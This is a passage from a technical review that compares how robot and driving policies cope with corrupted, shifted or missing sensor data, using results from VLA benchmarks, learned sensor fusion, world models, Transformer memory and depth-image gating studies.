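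Brady Zhou, Philipp Krähenbühl and Vladlen Koltun reached a similar conclusion in 2019 using simulated city driving, off-road trails and combat. In 2020, Bryan Chen, Sax and colleagues extended the work to manipulation and to real navigation robots. Their intermediate representations handled large scene changes better than domain randomization, which is training on randomly varied images.

This is good evidence that an explicit description of the scene helps a policy in new surroundings. But the three studies tested new surroundings with intact sensors. Their representations also included no margin of error that the policy could have used to detect a bad image.

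### Tasks that hardly need sensors

A policy can look robust because it makes little use of its sensors. In *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025) let policies that plan several actions ahead sense the state less often. On most of seven simulated tasks, the policies did about as well when they sensed only every fifth step. On three manipulation tasks (putting a nut on a peg, loading a coffee pod and threading a needle), they did almost as well when they sensed only once, at the start.

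This is largely because the simulators had perfect sensors and no randomness in their physics, so a policy with a perfect model could calculate every later state from the first. When Krishna and colleagues added random movements to a small grid world, sensing became more valuable.

LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks used in many papers on vision-language-action models (VLAs), has a similar weakness. *PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) describes a small policy whose cameras and joint sensors affect it only through an inference step. Without that step, the policy follows the instruction without sensor input, using movements it learned in training. It still completed 77% of the short LIBERO tasks, compared with 86% when it used its sensors, and 28% of the long tasks, compared with 41%.

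When a policy fails on LIBERO because of corrupted images, it would often have done better by ignoring them, so the missing information is not the main problem in those cases.

### VLAs with noisy or shifted cameras

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) tested 14 robot policies, eight of them VLAs, on 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair begin with identical actions, then something changes in one of them, for example an object moves, the camera shifts or noise appears in the images. Each policy's success rate fell by 11 to 26 percentage points on average. Sensor noise cut Fast-WAM's success rate from 43% to 0.3%.

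For three of the policies, Zhang and colleagues also shifted the camera before the task began. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 tasks completed.

| Policy | Original view | Shifted from the start | Shifted mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

X-VLA did far worse with a shifted camera than Sawada and Kasahara's small policy did with no sensing. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because LIBERO-MAX uses harder variants of the tasks.

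All three policies did better when the shift came later. This may simply be because the arm was already close to the object, rather than because the policies remembered the original view. X-VLA completed 106 tasks under both the original view and the late shift but failed them under the early shift. In 74 of these, the early shift kept the arm from ever getting within 18 cm of its target.

If a camera shifts, its calibration is wrong, but an explicit estimator can treat the camera's angles as unknowns and estimate them. The MonoRace team did this after crashes. X-VLA has no explicit variable for these angles that an engineer could correct.

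### Cleaning images before they reach the policy

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple remedy for sensor noise on 300 tasks. Partway through each task, the images became noisy and black rectangles covered 8% or 16% of them. A small program processed each image before X-VLA received it:

1. Estimate the noise level and look for black rectangles.
2. If either exceeds a threshold, fill in the rectangles from the surrounding pixels and smooth the image.
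3. Otherwise pass the image on unchanged.

The program needed no training, and X-VLA stayed the same. The experiment consisted of 1,800 runs, one clean and one corrupted for each task and method. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Processing | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 40.7 |
| Restore every image | 68.3 | 47.3 |
| Restore only images that fail the check | 67.0 | 47.7 |

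The selective version raised success on corrupted images by 7 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 11), recovering about a quarter of the loss from corruption, and had almost no effect on clean runs. It turned 33 failures into successes, but also turned 12 successes into failures.

The check detected the corruption every time the policy requested an action after the change. The remaining failures therefore probably come from poor repairs rather than missed faults. The program uses only the current image, so it fills a black rectangle with colours from around its edge, even if an earlier frame showed a bowl there. An estimator with memory could have kept the bowl's last known position. This experiment doesn't test that, because the program computes no state estimate.

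### Falling back on one good camera

A robot with several cameras should be able to continue when only one still shows something useful. In *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5 often can't. They tested it on 36 simulated manipulation skills and 11 navigation skills, 20 times each, and covered 30% to 70% of the affected images with black rectangles.

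In manipulation, the policy Yang and colleagues tested succeeded in 12.5% of runs with clean images. Corrupting a camera that showed nothing relevant reduced this to 9.4%. Leaving only one useful camera intact reduced it to 2.8%, or 20 of 720 runs. In navigation, where only the head camera matters and the wrist cameras mostly show the floor, corrupting just the wrist cameras cut success from 42.3% to 15.5%. The policy had learned to rely on irrelevant images that always accompanied the right action in its training data.

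Hiding random sensors during training, a common remedy, didn't help in this test. Navigation success with corrupted wrist cameras was still 15.5%, and manipulation success on clean images was only 7.5%. Yang and colleagues instead gave each camera a relevance score for every training frame, based on how much of the task's objects it showed. They then trained with two penalties, one for changes in the action when an irrelevant camera was corrupted, and one for changes when every camera except a highly relevant one was corrupted.

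| Success rate (%) | π0.5 | With relevance training |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, clean | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Manipulation, irrelevant camera corrupted | 9.4 | 16.5 |
| Manipulation, one useful camera left | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Navigation, clean | 42.3 | 40.9 |
| Navigation, wrist cameras corrupted | 15.5 | 37.3 |

On a real two-armed robot, success with an unfamiliar object in a camera's view rose from 30% to 85% across 40 runs. On another robot, with one camera and two touch sensors, success in the same test rose from 55% to 70% across 20 runs.

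The new training almost removed the harm from irrelevant cameras, but losing all but one useful camera still more than halved the number of manipulation successes. Some of that loss may be unavoidable if each view shows something the other lacks. Training also requires information about which objects matter, which comes from object outlines similar to the output of a modular perception system. After training, the policy receives the raw images as before, and nothing checks them for faults.

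### Fusion in a learned space

Reichlin and colleagues came closer to a conventional estimator. Their fusion module, METRICMM, weights each sensor by how closely it agrees with a prediction from the previous step, and the policy receives only the fused result, not the raw data. That result is a list of learned numbers rather than positions and speeds, so engineers can't read the state directly from it.

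The METRICMM experiments used simulated walking robots with a colour camera and a depth camera, and a simulated Fetch robot arm that also received a point cloud. The arm experiments corrupted two of the three sensors at once. By the counting argument for corrupted sensors, a majority vote would fail here. METRICMM has a better chance because its prediction acts as another source of information.

The table shows the average reward when the arm had to slide an object to a target and two sensors failed at random time steps. The second row is a network that simply joins the sensors' features. The third is the filter by Liu and colleagues that uses a transformer's attention to weight the sensors.

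| Fusion method | 10% of steps | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METRICMM | 9.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Joined features | 7.0 | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| Attention-based filter | 3.1 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The attention-based filter did worse than the network that simply joined the features. On a pick-and-place task with patches over the images, it did slightly better than METRICMM at 10% corruption but worse at 25%. Robustness therefore depended more on how the filter had learned to weight its sensors than on having a filter at all.

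An ablation on a pendulum supports this. Reichlin and colleagues removed the training terms that make distances in the learned space reflect the number of actions between states. The policy could still learn the task but was no longer robust to noise.

Another test shows why a single robustness score can mislead. When only the point cloud failed, a baseline that averaged the features with learned weights scored 9.3, higher than METRICMM's 7.9. But when the colour camera failed, the baseline scored −2.9 and METRICMM scored 7.3. The baseline had apparently learned not to use the point cloud, so losing it made no difference.

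The reported scores for the arm start at 10% corruption, so they don't show whether METRICMM loses any performance on clean data. METRICMM also adds both a memory and a new weighting rule, so the comparison with joined features doesn't separate their effects.

### Attacks on a modular lane keeper

*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes attacks on a driving system with two learned modules in the CARLA simulator. The first module marks the lane in the camera image. The second, the driving policy, computes a steering angle from both this lane mask and the original image, so the system has an explicit intermediate output but the policy still receives the raw data.

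The attacks assume full knowledge of the networks and change each pixel by no more than a set amount. The simpler method, FGSM, moves every pixel one step in the direction that increases the network's error. PGD repeats this in smaller steps. The thesis injected the altered images at different points to find out which module failed first. One setup attacked the lane detector and also passed the altered image on to the steering module, as would happen in a car where both modules share a camera.

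Attacks on the steering module quickly caused driving failures, while attacks on lane detection needed much larger changes to do similar damage. The steering attacks increased the steering error by orders of magnitude, but random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Training the steering module on attacked images made the car safer.

These results don't clearly favour either side. The lane mask was relatively hard to corrupt, which is encouraging for explicit estimates, but a good mask doesn't protect a policy that can also react to altered pixels. A steering module that received only the mask couldn't react to those pixels directly, but it would lose everything else in the image. An attacker could still target the lane detector, which was harder to fool but not immune.

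### World models that reject surprising inputs

The strongest alternatives to an explicit estimator learn to predict and check sensor data themselves. One such alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will observe next. In DreamerV3, one of the best known, a recurrent state $h_t$ summarises the past. The model predicts hidden variables $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, then revises them using the new sensor data $x_t$. The policy acts on $h_t$ and $z_t$ and never receives the sensor data directly.

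Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use the size of this revision to detect bad sensors:

$$\text{surprise} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the prediction, $q$ is the revised distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If surprise is abnormally high, the agent looks for a subset of its sensors that gives low surprise and ignores the others for that step. During training, sensors drop out at random so that the model learns to work with any subset.

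The tests used CARLA, with up to five failing sensors, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot navigation tasks. The corruption included glare, occlusion, jitter and delayed data, and at least one sensor always stayed intact. The agent kept more of its reward than an ordinary DreamerV3 agent or one that had only the random dropout in training. When tested on Gaussian noise, it roughly matched an agent trained on that same noise. The comparison with dropout training is the most informative because it comes close to isolating the benefit of choosing sensors while driving.

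The rule is similar to gating but has a bias that gating lacks. In a Kalman filter with one variable and gain $K$, the surprise would be

$$\tfrac12\big[K(d^2-1) - \ln(1-K)\big]$$

where $d^2$ is the normalised squared innovation. For correct readings, $d^2$ averages 1, and the average surprise is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-K)$. If the prediction has a variance of 4 m², this is 0.80 for the laser with variance 1 m² and 0.35 for the ultrasonic sensor with variance 4 m². The more precise sensor is more surprising because it contains more new information. An agent that minimises surprise may therefore drop a good sensor and keep a vague one. In the experiments this can't have been a serious problem, given the high rewards.

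For agents with a single camera, Zollicoffer and colleagues instead test each image by having the model reconstruct it without information about what came before. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent discards the image and continues with its own prediction. Once it accepts an image again, it updates its memory to match.

This design tests readings without using the running estimate, so a wrong estimate can't make it reject good readings, as happened with the robot on the wet floor. In a four-lane driving task, the method scored highest under every type of noise. But the test can't distinguish a broken camera from an unfamiliar scene. A car that meets something it has never seen could discard correct images when it most needs them and drive by prediction instead.

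### Memory without an estimator

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, give the best evidence for using a policy with memory and no separate estimator. They trained simulated robots to run and hop while some of their sensor readings kept dropping out. A Transformer that received a window of recent readings had the highest median reward on all four tasks. When all sensors worked, a network without memory was often best, because each complete set of readings already described the state.

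Recurrent networks remember the past by compressing it into a hidden state, but they rarely did much better than the network without memory and often had more very bad runs. The Transformer can look up any reading in its window directly. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that this helps it skip missing data, which can disrupt a recurrent network's hidden state.

The test was easier than handling most real faults in two ways. The policies received a flag for every missing reading, so they never had to detect a fault themselves. The outages were also very short. Sensors failed mainly in groups, and at each step a working group had a 55% chance of failing and a failed group had a 90% chance of recovering. Each reading was therefore available about 61% of the time, but the average outage lasted only about 1.1 steps, compared with 1.6 if readings had dropped out independently at the same overall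 rate. A policy could fill most gaps by copying the previous reading, which would not help if an encoder failed permanently.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also proved a limit on the average loss for a policy that reacts only to current readings and receives zero in place of missing ones:

$$\text{expected loss} \le \frac{L_Q\,L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1-p_i)\,h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of time that sensor $i$ works, and $h_i$ is the average size of its reading. $L_\pi$ measures how strongly the policy's actions respond to a changed reading, and $L_Q$ measures how strongly future reward depends on the action. As with a lower filter gain, a policy that reacts less strongly to its sensors can lose less reward when they fail. The bound adds up the sensors' separate effects, so it does not account for redundancy. Losing two equivalent position sensors at once may be disastrous even though losing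 either one alone may do no harm.

None of the baselines combined the flags with a Kalman filter, so the experiment shows that a Transformer beats other networks at this task, but not that it beats an estimator.

### Training on corrupted data

A designer can also train the policy on corrupted data so that it learns to cope. In *REDACT*, Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026) measured how far this training carries over to other kinds of corruption. The task was for a four-legged robot to cross gaps, hurdles and steps using a depth camera. They trained a standard convolutional network on one of four kinds of corruption at a time and tested it on all four.

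The table shows the percentage of successful runs at the highest severity of each corruption. Flying pixels are random pixels with a wrong depth, dropout removes irregular patches of the image, and a simulated vine sometimes hangs in front of the camera. The last row is the paper's own system, which was trained only on clean images.

| Training data | Clean | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Dropout | Vine |
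|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 86 | 9 | 37 | 4 | 38 |
| Flying pixels | 91 | 87 | 84 | 13 | 47 |
| Gaussian noise | 88 | 66 | 86 | 17 | 41 |
| Dropout | 78 | 36 | 72 | 69 | 41 |
| Vine | 88 | 2 | 25 | 4 | 83 |
| REDACT, clean only | 96 | 91 | 93 | 48 | 66 |

Training on a corruption worked very well for that corruption and usually didn't reduce success on clean images. The benefit transferred well between the two kinds of pixel noise but poorly between other corruptions. Training with the vine reduced success with flying pixels from 9% to 2%.

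REDACT divides the image into 24 regions. A small model for each region predicts the features of the whole image, and the system drops regions whose prediction is far from the median of the others. REDACT sets the thresholds from about 3,500 clean runs, using an approximate form of conformal prediction. As with corrupted sensors, the median is reliable only while most regions are intact.

Switching this gate off in the same trained policy lowers success from 66% to 39% with the vine and from 48% to 40% with dropout. It makes no clear difference with Gaussian noise or on clean images. Noise spread over the whole image shifts all the guesses together, so the gate detects it no better than chance. REDACT's high scores on pixel noise come mostly from a better image network. When Kirdwichai and colleagues replaced that network with the standard one and kept the gate, success with flying pixels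 fell to 32%.

REDACT kept its advantage on a real robot. When unfamiliar pillars stood beside a hurdle, it succeeded in all five attempts, while two earlier systems failed every attempt, often by steering into the pillars. In a forest, REDACT crossed fallen logs in 14 of 20 attempts.

Architecture and training data complement each other. Training with the vine raised REDACT's success on that corruption from 66% to 96%, and results on the other kinds of corruption stayed the same or improved slightly. Training with dropout, however, lowered success with flying pixels from 91% to 75%.

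### Signs of internal state estimation

A policy without an explicit estimator may still compute something like a state estimate, but it needs either some form of memory or a single set of readings that determines the state. A typical VLA that receives only the current images can infer where objects appear to be, but it can't retain their positions during a camera blackout.

DreamerV3 comes closest to maintaining a belief in the POMDP sense. It predicts and corrects a hidden state as a filter does, and its policy depends entirely on that state. Unlike in a modular system, engineers can't read the state's variables directly.

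Sawada and Kasahara built PredVLA around the same idea. The network predicts what the cameras and joint sensors will measure, and an optimiser adjusts hidden variables to fit the last 40 steps. This resembles a small factor graph with learned variables in place of positions. Performance on the short tasks fell by 9 percentage points when the optimiser was switched off, so the inferred state contributed to control.

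An internal estimate can also be fragile. When Sawada and Kasahara replaced half of the camera data with data from an unrelated run, success changed by less than 5 percentage points. Replacing a quarter of the joint data reduced success on one set of tasks by 50 points, to about 40%. The policy completed 78% of those tasks when it ignored its sensors. The optimiser minimises squared errors and has no gate to limit the influence of false readings.

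In another experiment, they removed the inference step and its hidden variables and retrained the network, which then completed 64% of the short tasks without images. Adding raw images as a direct input reduced this to 49%. This seems to support hiding raw data, but the experiment only compares raw images with no images. It suggests that a network with fewer than a million trained parameters easily learns to misuse images. Large VLAs also receive images directly, yet they exceed 95% on LIBERO.

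The evidence for the Transformer in the dropout experiments is only indirect. The model must use earlier readings to do so well, but the gaps are so short that it may do little more than copy them. Researchers could try to decode the missing readings from its internal features during long outages, then alter those features to test whether the policy relies on them, as with SkyDreamer's hidden state.

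### What each comparison changed

The table lists how the two sides of each comparison differed. "Same" means that both sides had the same arrangement. No comparison adds a sensor, and none adds a readable state estimate or hides the raw data while keeping everything else fixed. Most of the measured gains come from better rules for weighting, repairing or rejecting data, and a designer could use these rules with or without an explicit state estimate.

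| Comparison | Extra sensors | Memory | Explicit state | Raw data hidden from policy | Result under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: image restoration off or on | Same | Same | Same (none) | Same (no) | Success 41% → 48% |
| Yang and colleagues: ordinary or relevance training | Same | Same | Same (none) | Same (no) | Success 3% → 6% with one useful camera |
| Reichlin and colleagues: joined features or METRICMM | Same | Added | Same (learned numbers only) | Same (yes) | Reward 4.0 → 6.0 with failures in 50% of steps |
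| *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*: attack on lane detection or steering | Same | Same | Same (lane mask) | Same (no) | Steering fails under smaller changes |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues: dropout training without or with sensor selection | Same | Same | Same (learned numbers only) | Same (yes) | Higher reward |
| Vogt-Lowell and colleagues: network without memory or Transformer | Same | Added | Same (no estimator) | Same (no) | Higher median reward on four tasks |
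| Kirdwichai and colleagues: gate off or on | Same | Same | Same (learned numbers only) | Same (yes, for depth images) | Success 39% → 66% with the vine |
| Sawada and Kasahara: inference off or on | Same | Same | Learned estimate updated from sensors | Same (yes) | Success 78% → about 40% with a quarter of joint data false |
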